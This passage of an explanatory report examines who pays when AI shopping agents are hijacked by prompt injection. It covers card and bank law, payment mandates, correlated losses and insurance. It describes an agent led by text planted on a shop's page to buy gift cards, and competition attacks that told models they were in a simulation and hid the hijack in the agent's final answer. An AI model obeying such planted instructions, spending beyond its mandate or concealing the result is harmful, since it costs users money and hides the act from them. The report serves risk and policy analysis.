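The test under Regulation Z is whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An instruction to buy shoes gives the agent actual authority to buy them and probably implied authority to pay for delivery, but neither covers buying gift cards. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, since the shop sees an agent with valid payment details. The cardholder could answer that they did nothing to suggest that the attacker could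 place orders.

Credit cardholders can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This right is more useful after an honest mistake, such as the wrong shoes, than after the hijacking, because the shop delivered the gift card codes exactly as ordered. A hijacking victim does, however, have a better claim that the payment was unauthorized.

If the issuer accepts the fraud claim, it can try to pass the loss to the shop through a chargeback. The shop's usual evidence, a device and internet address that match the customer's earlier purchases, may be unavailable if the agent connected from its provider's servers.

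Goodwin also warns merchants that a user who dislikes what an agent chose has a reason to claim falsely that the delivery failed or the purchase was unauthorized. Large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's provider cover these losses, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

### Banks have started to write their own answer

According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the American banks Citi, PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America changed their terms in October and November 2026 to hold customers responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts. Citi's terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

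Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*).

These terms may not decide who pays, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, voids any agreement in which consumers waive their rights under it. If a court decided that the attacker made the transfer, a bank could not rely on its terms to refuse a refund. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits to test how consumer protection law applies to agents.

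The terms mainly target customers who give an agent their online banking login. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major banks have found agents they never vetted operating inside customers' accounts. Sharing a login is riskier than letting an agent make a card purchase, because the agent may be able to empty the account. Wells Fargo's terms cover its online, mobile and business banking channels, so they may not apply to an agent that pays a shop by card.

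Banks have good reason to worry about software they cannot inspect. But Citi exempts customers who use its own agents from the added liability, so the same error could cost a customer nothing or $400, depending on who made the agent. The exemption gives Citi a reason to make its agents safe, but it also gives customers a reason to choose them over a competitor's agent that might be safer.

### Would the user get a refund in Europe?

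Under the EU's PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the user confirmed the gift card purchase in a banking app, which would normally have shown the amount and the payee, the bank would have a strong case that the user consented.

If the agent paid without asking, the user is in a better position. The bank has to prove that the payment was authorized, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. If the bank can't prove it, it generally has to refund the user before it can argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent.

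A bank could also argue that the user consented in advance by giving the agent a budget. PSD2 predates shopping agents and does not specify whether a general instruction to buy shoes counts as consent to whatever the agent buys. The refunds for bank impersonation in the planned Payment Services Regulation would not cover a purchase caused by an instruction planted on a shop's page.

The UK kept similar rules for cards after it left the EU. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act also protects a borrower when the person using the card is not "acting, or to be treated as acting," as the borrower's agent. This raises the same question as American law, which is whether the AI agent or the attacker made the purchase.

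Britain's mandatory refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud do not cover card payments. It is unclear whether the user would have qualified for a refund if the agent had sent the £300 or so by Faster Payments instead, because the scammer deceived the agent rather than the user.

### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are trying to make these disputes easier to settle by recording what the user authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with digital signatures. The user's device signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the device signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

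Davis Wright Tremaine describes two AP2 records. An Intent Mandate contains the user's instructions to the agent, such as a price limit or a preferred merchant. A Cart Mandate confirms a specific purchase. Either the user approves that purchase, or the agent makes it within the limits already set.

Visa and Mastercard concentrate on identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives agents credentials that acquirers and issuers can check. Mastercard Agent Pay uses a token that links a particular agent to a customer's account and to what the customer authorized.

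Suppose the user signed an Intent Mandate for purchases of up to $500 and did not restrict the goods or the shop. In the dispute over the gift cards, the records would show the following.

| Record | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard agent credential | The user's real agent placed the order |
| Intent Mandate | The user allowed purchases of up to $500 |
| Cart Mandate | The agent bought $400 of gift cards, within that limit |

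All of this is true but doesn't reveal the attack, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine credentials. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar point about honest errors. A signature can prove what a user authorized, but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in their interest.

The records could even hurt the user, because a bank could present the signed $500 limit as proof of consent. Without a mandate, the user could at least point to the request for running shoes.

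A narrower mandate is more useful against an attacker, provided that someone checks it before the payment goes through.

| Mandate | Do the gift cards pass? | What the attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500, any goods, any shop | Yes | Almost anything under $500 |
| Up to $500, running shoes only | No | A fake shop that claims to sell shoes |
| Up to $150, running shoes, two named shops | No | Making the agent buy the wrong shoes |

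In the last row, an attacker who wants money gets very little, more because of the mandate's limits than because of the signature. The NCSC similarly advises limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The attacker may also act before the user signs the mandate. If the agent drafts it after reading a malicious page, the agent could propose broader limits than the user needs, and a hurried user might sign them.

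### The missing link between the records

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction. The agent might have paid using a permission the user had granted weeks earlier for something else.

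Luitel proposes giving each task a short-lived reference number that every company involved would store. The retailer would check the user's signed limits before accepting the order. This would stop the shirt purchase, and also the gift cards if the limits ruled them out.

If the limits allowed the gift cards, an investigator would need to see what the agent had read. The planted text might still be in the provider's logs, even if the attacker had removed it from the web page. With that evidence, the investigator could tell a hijacking from a mistake by the agent or a purchase the user regrets. However, the provider might have to pay if its logs contained evidence of a hijacking, so it would have to be required to keep them and let someone else examine them.

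A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require records that link the different companies' systems. AP2 does not settle how long companies must keep their evidence or who bears the loss.

### Rules and limits in current products

Visa has begun to set rules for providers whose AI agents pay by card. According to Goodwin, a provider must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. Following the rules probably protects a provider from Visa's fines, but a user can still sue it for exceeding its authority. Since the user decides the limit on each purchase, a careless user can still set a high one.

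American Express has gone further by promising protection to its cardholders. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to agents' transactions. Cardholders can also set spending limits and preferred merchants. American Express often acts as both network and issuer, so it can organize such protection more easily than a network with thousands of issuers can.

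On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents, called dots, make purchases for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

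This would probably stop the gift card attack, because the user would see $400 of gift cards instead of the shoes. An attacker would do better to direct the agent to a fake shop with a convincing listing for the shoes. If the user approved that purchase and the shoes never came, the ordinary card dispute for undelivered goods should apply.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes. Wagman adds that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants. A user who approved the gift cards without reading the screen would therefore depend mainly on the card issuer for a refund, and the issuer could cite the fingerprint or face scan as evidence of consent.

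OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would remove the approval screen, the best protection in the current design, and disputes would then depend on the limits.

Some businesses avoid the question by refusing agents. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has announced it will block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin.

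### Who should pay?

A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney spoke in a November discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, the agent's provider is a strong candidate for most hijackings. The provider trains the model, chooses its safeguards and can see the page that contained the attack. In a $400 gift card purchase, for example, the card issuer sees only a payment to a gift card seller, and the seller sees only an order. The user is a better candidate if they ignored a clear approval screen, and the seller might be if it instantly sent the codes to an address it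 had never seen.

It is harder to say whether providers could afford it. The figures below give the expected cost of $400 losses under two combinations of exposure and success rates from the earlier comparison with card fraud.

| Tasks that meet an attack | Attacks that succeed | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.00004 |
| 1 in 100 | 12.8% | $0.51 |

A provider could easily absorb the first cost. The second would be a serious problem for a company that charges a flat monthly fee, especially since OpenAI currently takes no share of Wallet purchases. Card issuers can cover fraud losses with interchange fees, and AI providers may need a similar source of income before they can offer such refunds.

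Banks have not agreed on a solution. In a June 2026 exchange published by Rep. Bill Foster's office (*Bank Policy Institute*, 2026), Foster asked what should happen when an agent makes an unauthorized payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully, but she did not say who should pay.

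The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. Consumer advocates attended the symposium that informed its white paper, but the paper does not attribute views to them because of the event's confidentiality rules.

Wagman doubts that private rules will allocate losses well, because every company writing them would prefer someone else to pay. The banks' new terms support this reasonable concern. But Wagman's own example of a successful liability rule, the shift for chip cards, came from the card networks, not a legislature. Visa's registration requirement gives Visa some of the same power over AI providers, at least while their agents pay by card.

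That power would weaken if agents moved to other payment systems. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose new systems based on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, and that these systems may lack chargebacks and zero-liability promises. The user might save a few dollars in fees but have no one to ask for the $400 back.

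## Would losses from hijacked agents come singly or all at once?

Most hijackings would probably affect one user or company at a time, but an attack that works on many agents could cause thousands of losses within hours. No attack of this kind had caused a major loss by July 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AI insurance report whose lead author works for an AI insurer.

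### The same average loss with a different worst case

Suppose a million agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of being hijacked in a year, and each hijacking costs $100. The expected yearly total is 1,000 hijackings, or $100,000. If the hijackings are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is about $3,200, so the total would be between $94,000 and $106,000 in about 95 percent of years.

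Now suppose the only danger is a single exploit that would hijack every agent, and it has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a given year. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the actual loss is either nothing or $100 million. The standard deviation is about $3.2 million, a thousand times what it was before.

Real losses are likely to fall between these extremes. If *n* agents each have a probability *p* of losing *L*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

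*L* × √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3,200 |
| 0.0001 | $32,000 |
| 0.01 | $316,000 |
| 1 | $3.2 million |

A correlation of 0.0001 between agents' losses would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two agents. But a million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so the same correlation would make the standard deviation of their total losses about ten times what it would be if the losses were independent.

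Past losses are also a poor guide to this kind of risk. If all losses came from the single exploit, a company would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without any. A company that set aside enough to cover all but the worst year in 200 would hold about $108,000 if losses were independent, but nothing if they all came from the exploit.

### Card losses that came together

Card losses are not fully independent either, because one weakness can expose many customers at once. In November 2016, attackers took £2.26 million from customers of Britain's Tesco Bank in 48 hours. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA fines Tesco Bank for failing to prevent cyber attack* (2018), they appear to have used an algorithm to generate valid debit card numbers, so they did not need to steal personal data. Computing's *Tesco Bank fined £16.4m by FCA over 2016 cyber attack* explains that the bank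 had issued cards with sequential numbers, which made the card details easier to predict.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the bank had received a specific warning about such an attack but did not properly address it until the attack had started. The bank stopped a significant percentage of the unauthorized transactions and fully compensated its customers. The FCA fined it £16.4 million, about seven times what the attackers took.

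A larger case involved prepaid debit cards from two banks in the Middle East. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted* describes how hackers broke into the companies that processed the cards, raised the balances and effectively removed the withdrawal limits. They sent the card data to crews around the world, who copied it onto other cards and withdrew cash.

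| Date | Cash-machine transactions | Countries | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2012 | More than 4,500 | About 20 | About $5 million |
| February 19–20, 2013 | About 36,000 | 24 | About $40 million in 10 hours |

These figures come from the prosecutors' original allegations. Three members of the New York crew later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Both cases show how card systems limit a shared loss. The total depends on how many accounts the attackers can reach, how much they can take from each, and how long they have. Withdrawals in the February attack averaged about $1,100. A $300 limit per withdrawal would have kept the total for the same 36,000 withdrawals to $10.8 million, and a daily limit per card could have reduced it further. This is why the hackers removed the limits first. An agent's spending limit should likewise be stored where a hijacked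 agent cannot change it.

Blocking the cards limits how long the thefts can continue. With each hour of delay, the crews took about $4 million more. Reissuing cards with new numbers then makes the stolen details useless. But at Tesco Bank, the new numbers would have been just as easy to guess if the bank had kept issuing them in sequence.

The whole $40 million involved one bank's cards, but it was only about 0.1 percent of the card fraud that the Nilson Report counted worldwide for 2024.

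### Can one attack work on many models?

The best evidence that agents share weaknesses comes from public competitions to hijack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

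Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. There were only 44 of these attacks, so the percentages are rough. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. For example, those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1 percent of the time. An attacker who finds a way to hijack the best-defended agent may therefore be able to hijack many others.

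One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participant told the model that it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel, and had to change only a few words for each new target.

An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. One adaptable template worked for 45 to 58 percent of the harmful behaviors tested on three Google models, and for 33 percent on one model each from Cohere and Meta. Models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses, and the paper warns of correlated failures. But in many of these attacks someone was chatting directly with the agent, so they are weaker evidence about instructions hidden in web pages or emails.

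Attacks probably spread less easily in practice than in the competitions. In the one that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They could also adapt a successful attack to another model, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

Both competitions also used models that are now old. Gray Swan, which runs them, has repeated the later one several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also organized a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them, which should give more realistic evidence.

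### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Research on ordinary questions also suggests that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, versus 33 percent for random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so the best models from different companies may be less independent than they appear.

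Copies of one model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents that used the same model. The number of independent forecasters that *n* such agents are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a million to only about 1.5. We cannot use 0.68 as the correlation between hijackings, because a bad forecast is not a successful attack. But it shows that adding more copies of a model may do little to spread the risk.

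These measurements depend on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the apparent excess agreement can almost disappear when that baseline changes. For example, if two students both miss the hardest question on an exam, that is little evidence that they think alike.

This objection matters less to an insurer. If the same attack hijacks a million agents, the insurer has to pay whether the models are unusually similar or the attack is very good. The objection matters more to a company deciding whether to use several models, because doing so would give little protection against an attack that works on nearly every model.

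### How concentrated are the models?

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80 percent of the enterprise market for access to the foundation models that companies build their agents on.

Suppose the million agents in the example were split equally among several models, each with its own 0.1 percent yearly chance of an exploit that hijacks every agent using it.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one exploit in a year | Loss from one exploit | Standard deviation |
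|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $100 million | $3.2 million |
| 3 | 0.3% | $33 million | $1.8 million |
| 10 | 1.0% | $10 million | $1.0 million |

The expected loss is $100,000 in every row. Using more models makes mass hijackings more frequent but smaller. The benefit shrinks if the same attack works on several models, as it did in the competitions.

Agents can also share a weakness in their other software. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that could have leaked customer data from any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes common exposure, in which many agents have the same weakness, from contagion, in which one compromised agent affects others. A hijacked email agent could, for example, send the malicious instructions to everyone in its user's address book. Researchers have demonstrated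 attacks that spread this way.

### Why one exploit might not reach every agent

An attacker has to put the instructions where agents will read them. A malicious recipe page reaches only the agents that visit it, but a popular code library or a mass email could reach far more.

An attack also works only on agents that have the tools to carry it out. An instruction to buy gift cards has no effect on an agent that cannot spend money. Dziemian and colleagues found that the best attack strategies mostly differed between coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that use other tools.

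Concentration also has an advantage, because a provider that runs millions of agents can look for the same suspicious text across all of them and block it everywhere. If hundreds of companies ran their own copies of a model, each would have to install the fix. Suppose an exploit hijacks 10,000 of the million agents every hour. The loss is $5 million if the provider blocks it after five hours and $72 million if the provider takes three days.

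It may be hard to notice the attack that quickly. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final answer hid what had happened. Trout and colleagues point out that many developers keep a backup model from another provider, but this helps more with an outage than with a hijacking, because a company has no reason to switch models while its agents appear to work normally.

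A loss that hits every agent at once therefore seems unlikely, but it would also be wrong to assume that losses are fully independent. An exploit could more plausibly hijack a few percent of one provider's agents before anyone stops it. In the example, even 3 percent would cost $3 million, or 30 times the expected annual loss.

### How insurers price losses with a common cause

Insurers faced a similar problem with computer worms, which infected huge numbers of Windows computers in the early 2000s. Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria studied the problem in a 2006 paper summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*. They distinguished internal correlation, among one firm's computers, from global correlation, across the firms an insurer covers. Internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance, and global correlation affects the price an insurer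 has to charge.

An attack by a dishonest employee can damage many of a firm's systems but usually doesn't affect other firms. This makes it a good risk to insure, even though the firm's loss could be large. A worm can hit all of an insurer's customers at once. When a company gives its own AI agents careless permissions, the risk is like that of a dishonest employee, while an exploit in a popular model is more like a worm.

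The price difference can be very large. Suppose an insurer covers all one million agents and pays 8 percent a year on the capital it holds for claims.

| | Independent losses | One shared exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per agent | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Capital needed above the expected total | About $10,000 | About $100 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per agent | Less than $0.001 | About $8 |
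| Break-even premium per agent | About $0.10 | About $8.10 |

Few people would pay $8.10 to insure against an average loss of ten cents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that customers would be unwilling to pay a premium high enough to cover the worst-case losses from the failure of a widely used model.

### AI exclusions

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from existing policies. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which insure businesses against claims by other people. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Generative AI, as defined in *Verisk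 to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained model that can create text or code, so the exclusion would apply to nearly every agent in this example.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80 percent of the filings, while *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41 percent, with less than 1 percent rejected. The lower figure may include many filings still awaiting a decision. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies,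 and that most business customers had not checked their cover.

Money stolen through a hijacked agent would more likely lead to a claim on a cyber or crime policy. The insurer and policyholder might then dispute whether prompt injection counts as unauthorized access to a computer system, since the agent had permission to use it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers, after years of defining what counts as a hack, are changing their policies to deal with agents.

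### Specialist AI policies

Some insurers now sell cover for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, offers up to $50 million. Another specialist, Armilla, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers took a public position on whether a product covered a threat, they claimed coverage 53 percent of the time. This figure reflects advertising more than actual protection, because the researchers relied mainly on public descriptions and did not examine signed policies.

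None of the products covered the combined losses of many policyholders after one model failed. Such losses are difficult to cover because an insurer that sold policies with $50 million limits to 100 companies using the same model could owe $5 billion after a single exploit. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model's provider. But without good logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

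Policies also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose an exploit costs a company $100 on each of 5,000 agents, and its policy has a $1,000 deductible per event. The insurer pays $499,000 if the hijackings count as one event and nothing if they count as 5,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

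Larger losses may need different arrangements, and Leung and colleagues consider shared insurance pools, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Such a bond needs a clear trigger, and insurers have not agreed on one for AI. A provider's outage would be an easy trigger to observe, but a mass hijacking might not cause an outage.

### What loss caps would change

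A cap can reduce the total loss or just move it to someone else. The table shows four arrangements for the million agents that share one exploit.

| Cap | Expected yearly loss | Loss if the exploit appears | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100 million | $3.2 million |
| Each agent can lose at most $20 | $20,000 | $20 million | $630,000 |
| Provider stops all payments once losses reach $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million | $320,000 |
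| Provider owes users at most $10 million | $100,000 | $100 million | $3.2 million |

The $20 cap helps whether losses are independent or shared, because it cuts each loss by 80 percent. But it has to cover the whole attack, since a limit of $20 a day would still allow a $100 loss over five days.

A provider-wide stop at $10 million would prevent 90 percent of the loss from the shared exploit, and independent losses, which total about $100,000 a year, would almost never trigger it. Such a stop is harder to build because the provider does not know immediately which payments are fraudulent, so it might have to stop payments when an unusual number of agents start paying the same new recipient. A false alarm would interrupt a million users, and an attacker might cause one deliberately.

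Capping the provider's liability does not reduce the total loss. If the exploit appeared, the provider would pay $10 million and the users would bear the other $90 million, or $90 each. The cap would make the provider easier to insure, but give it less reason to stop an attack once losses had passed $10 million.
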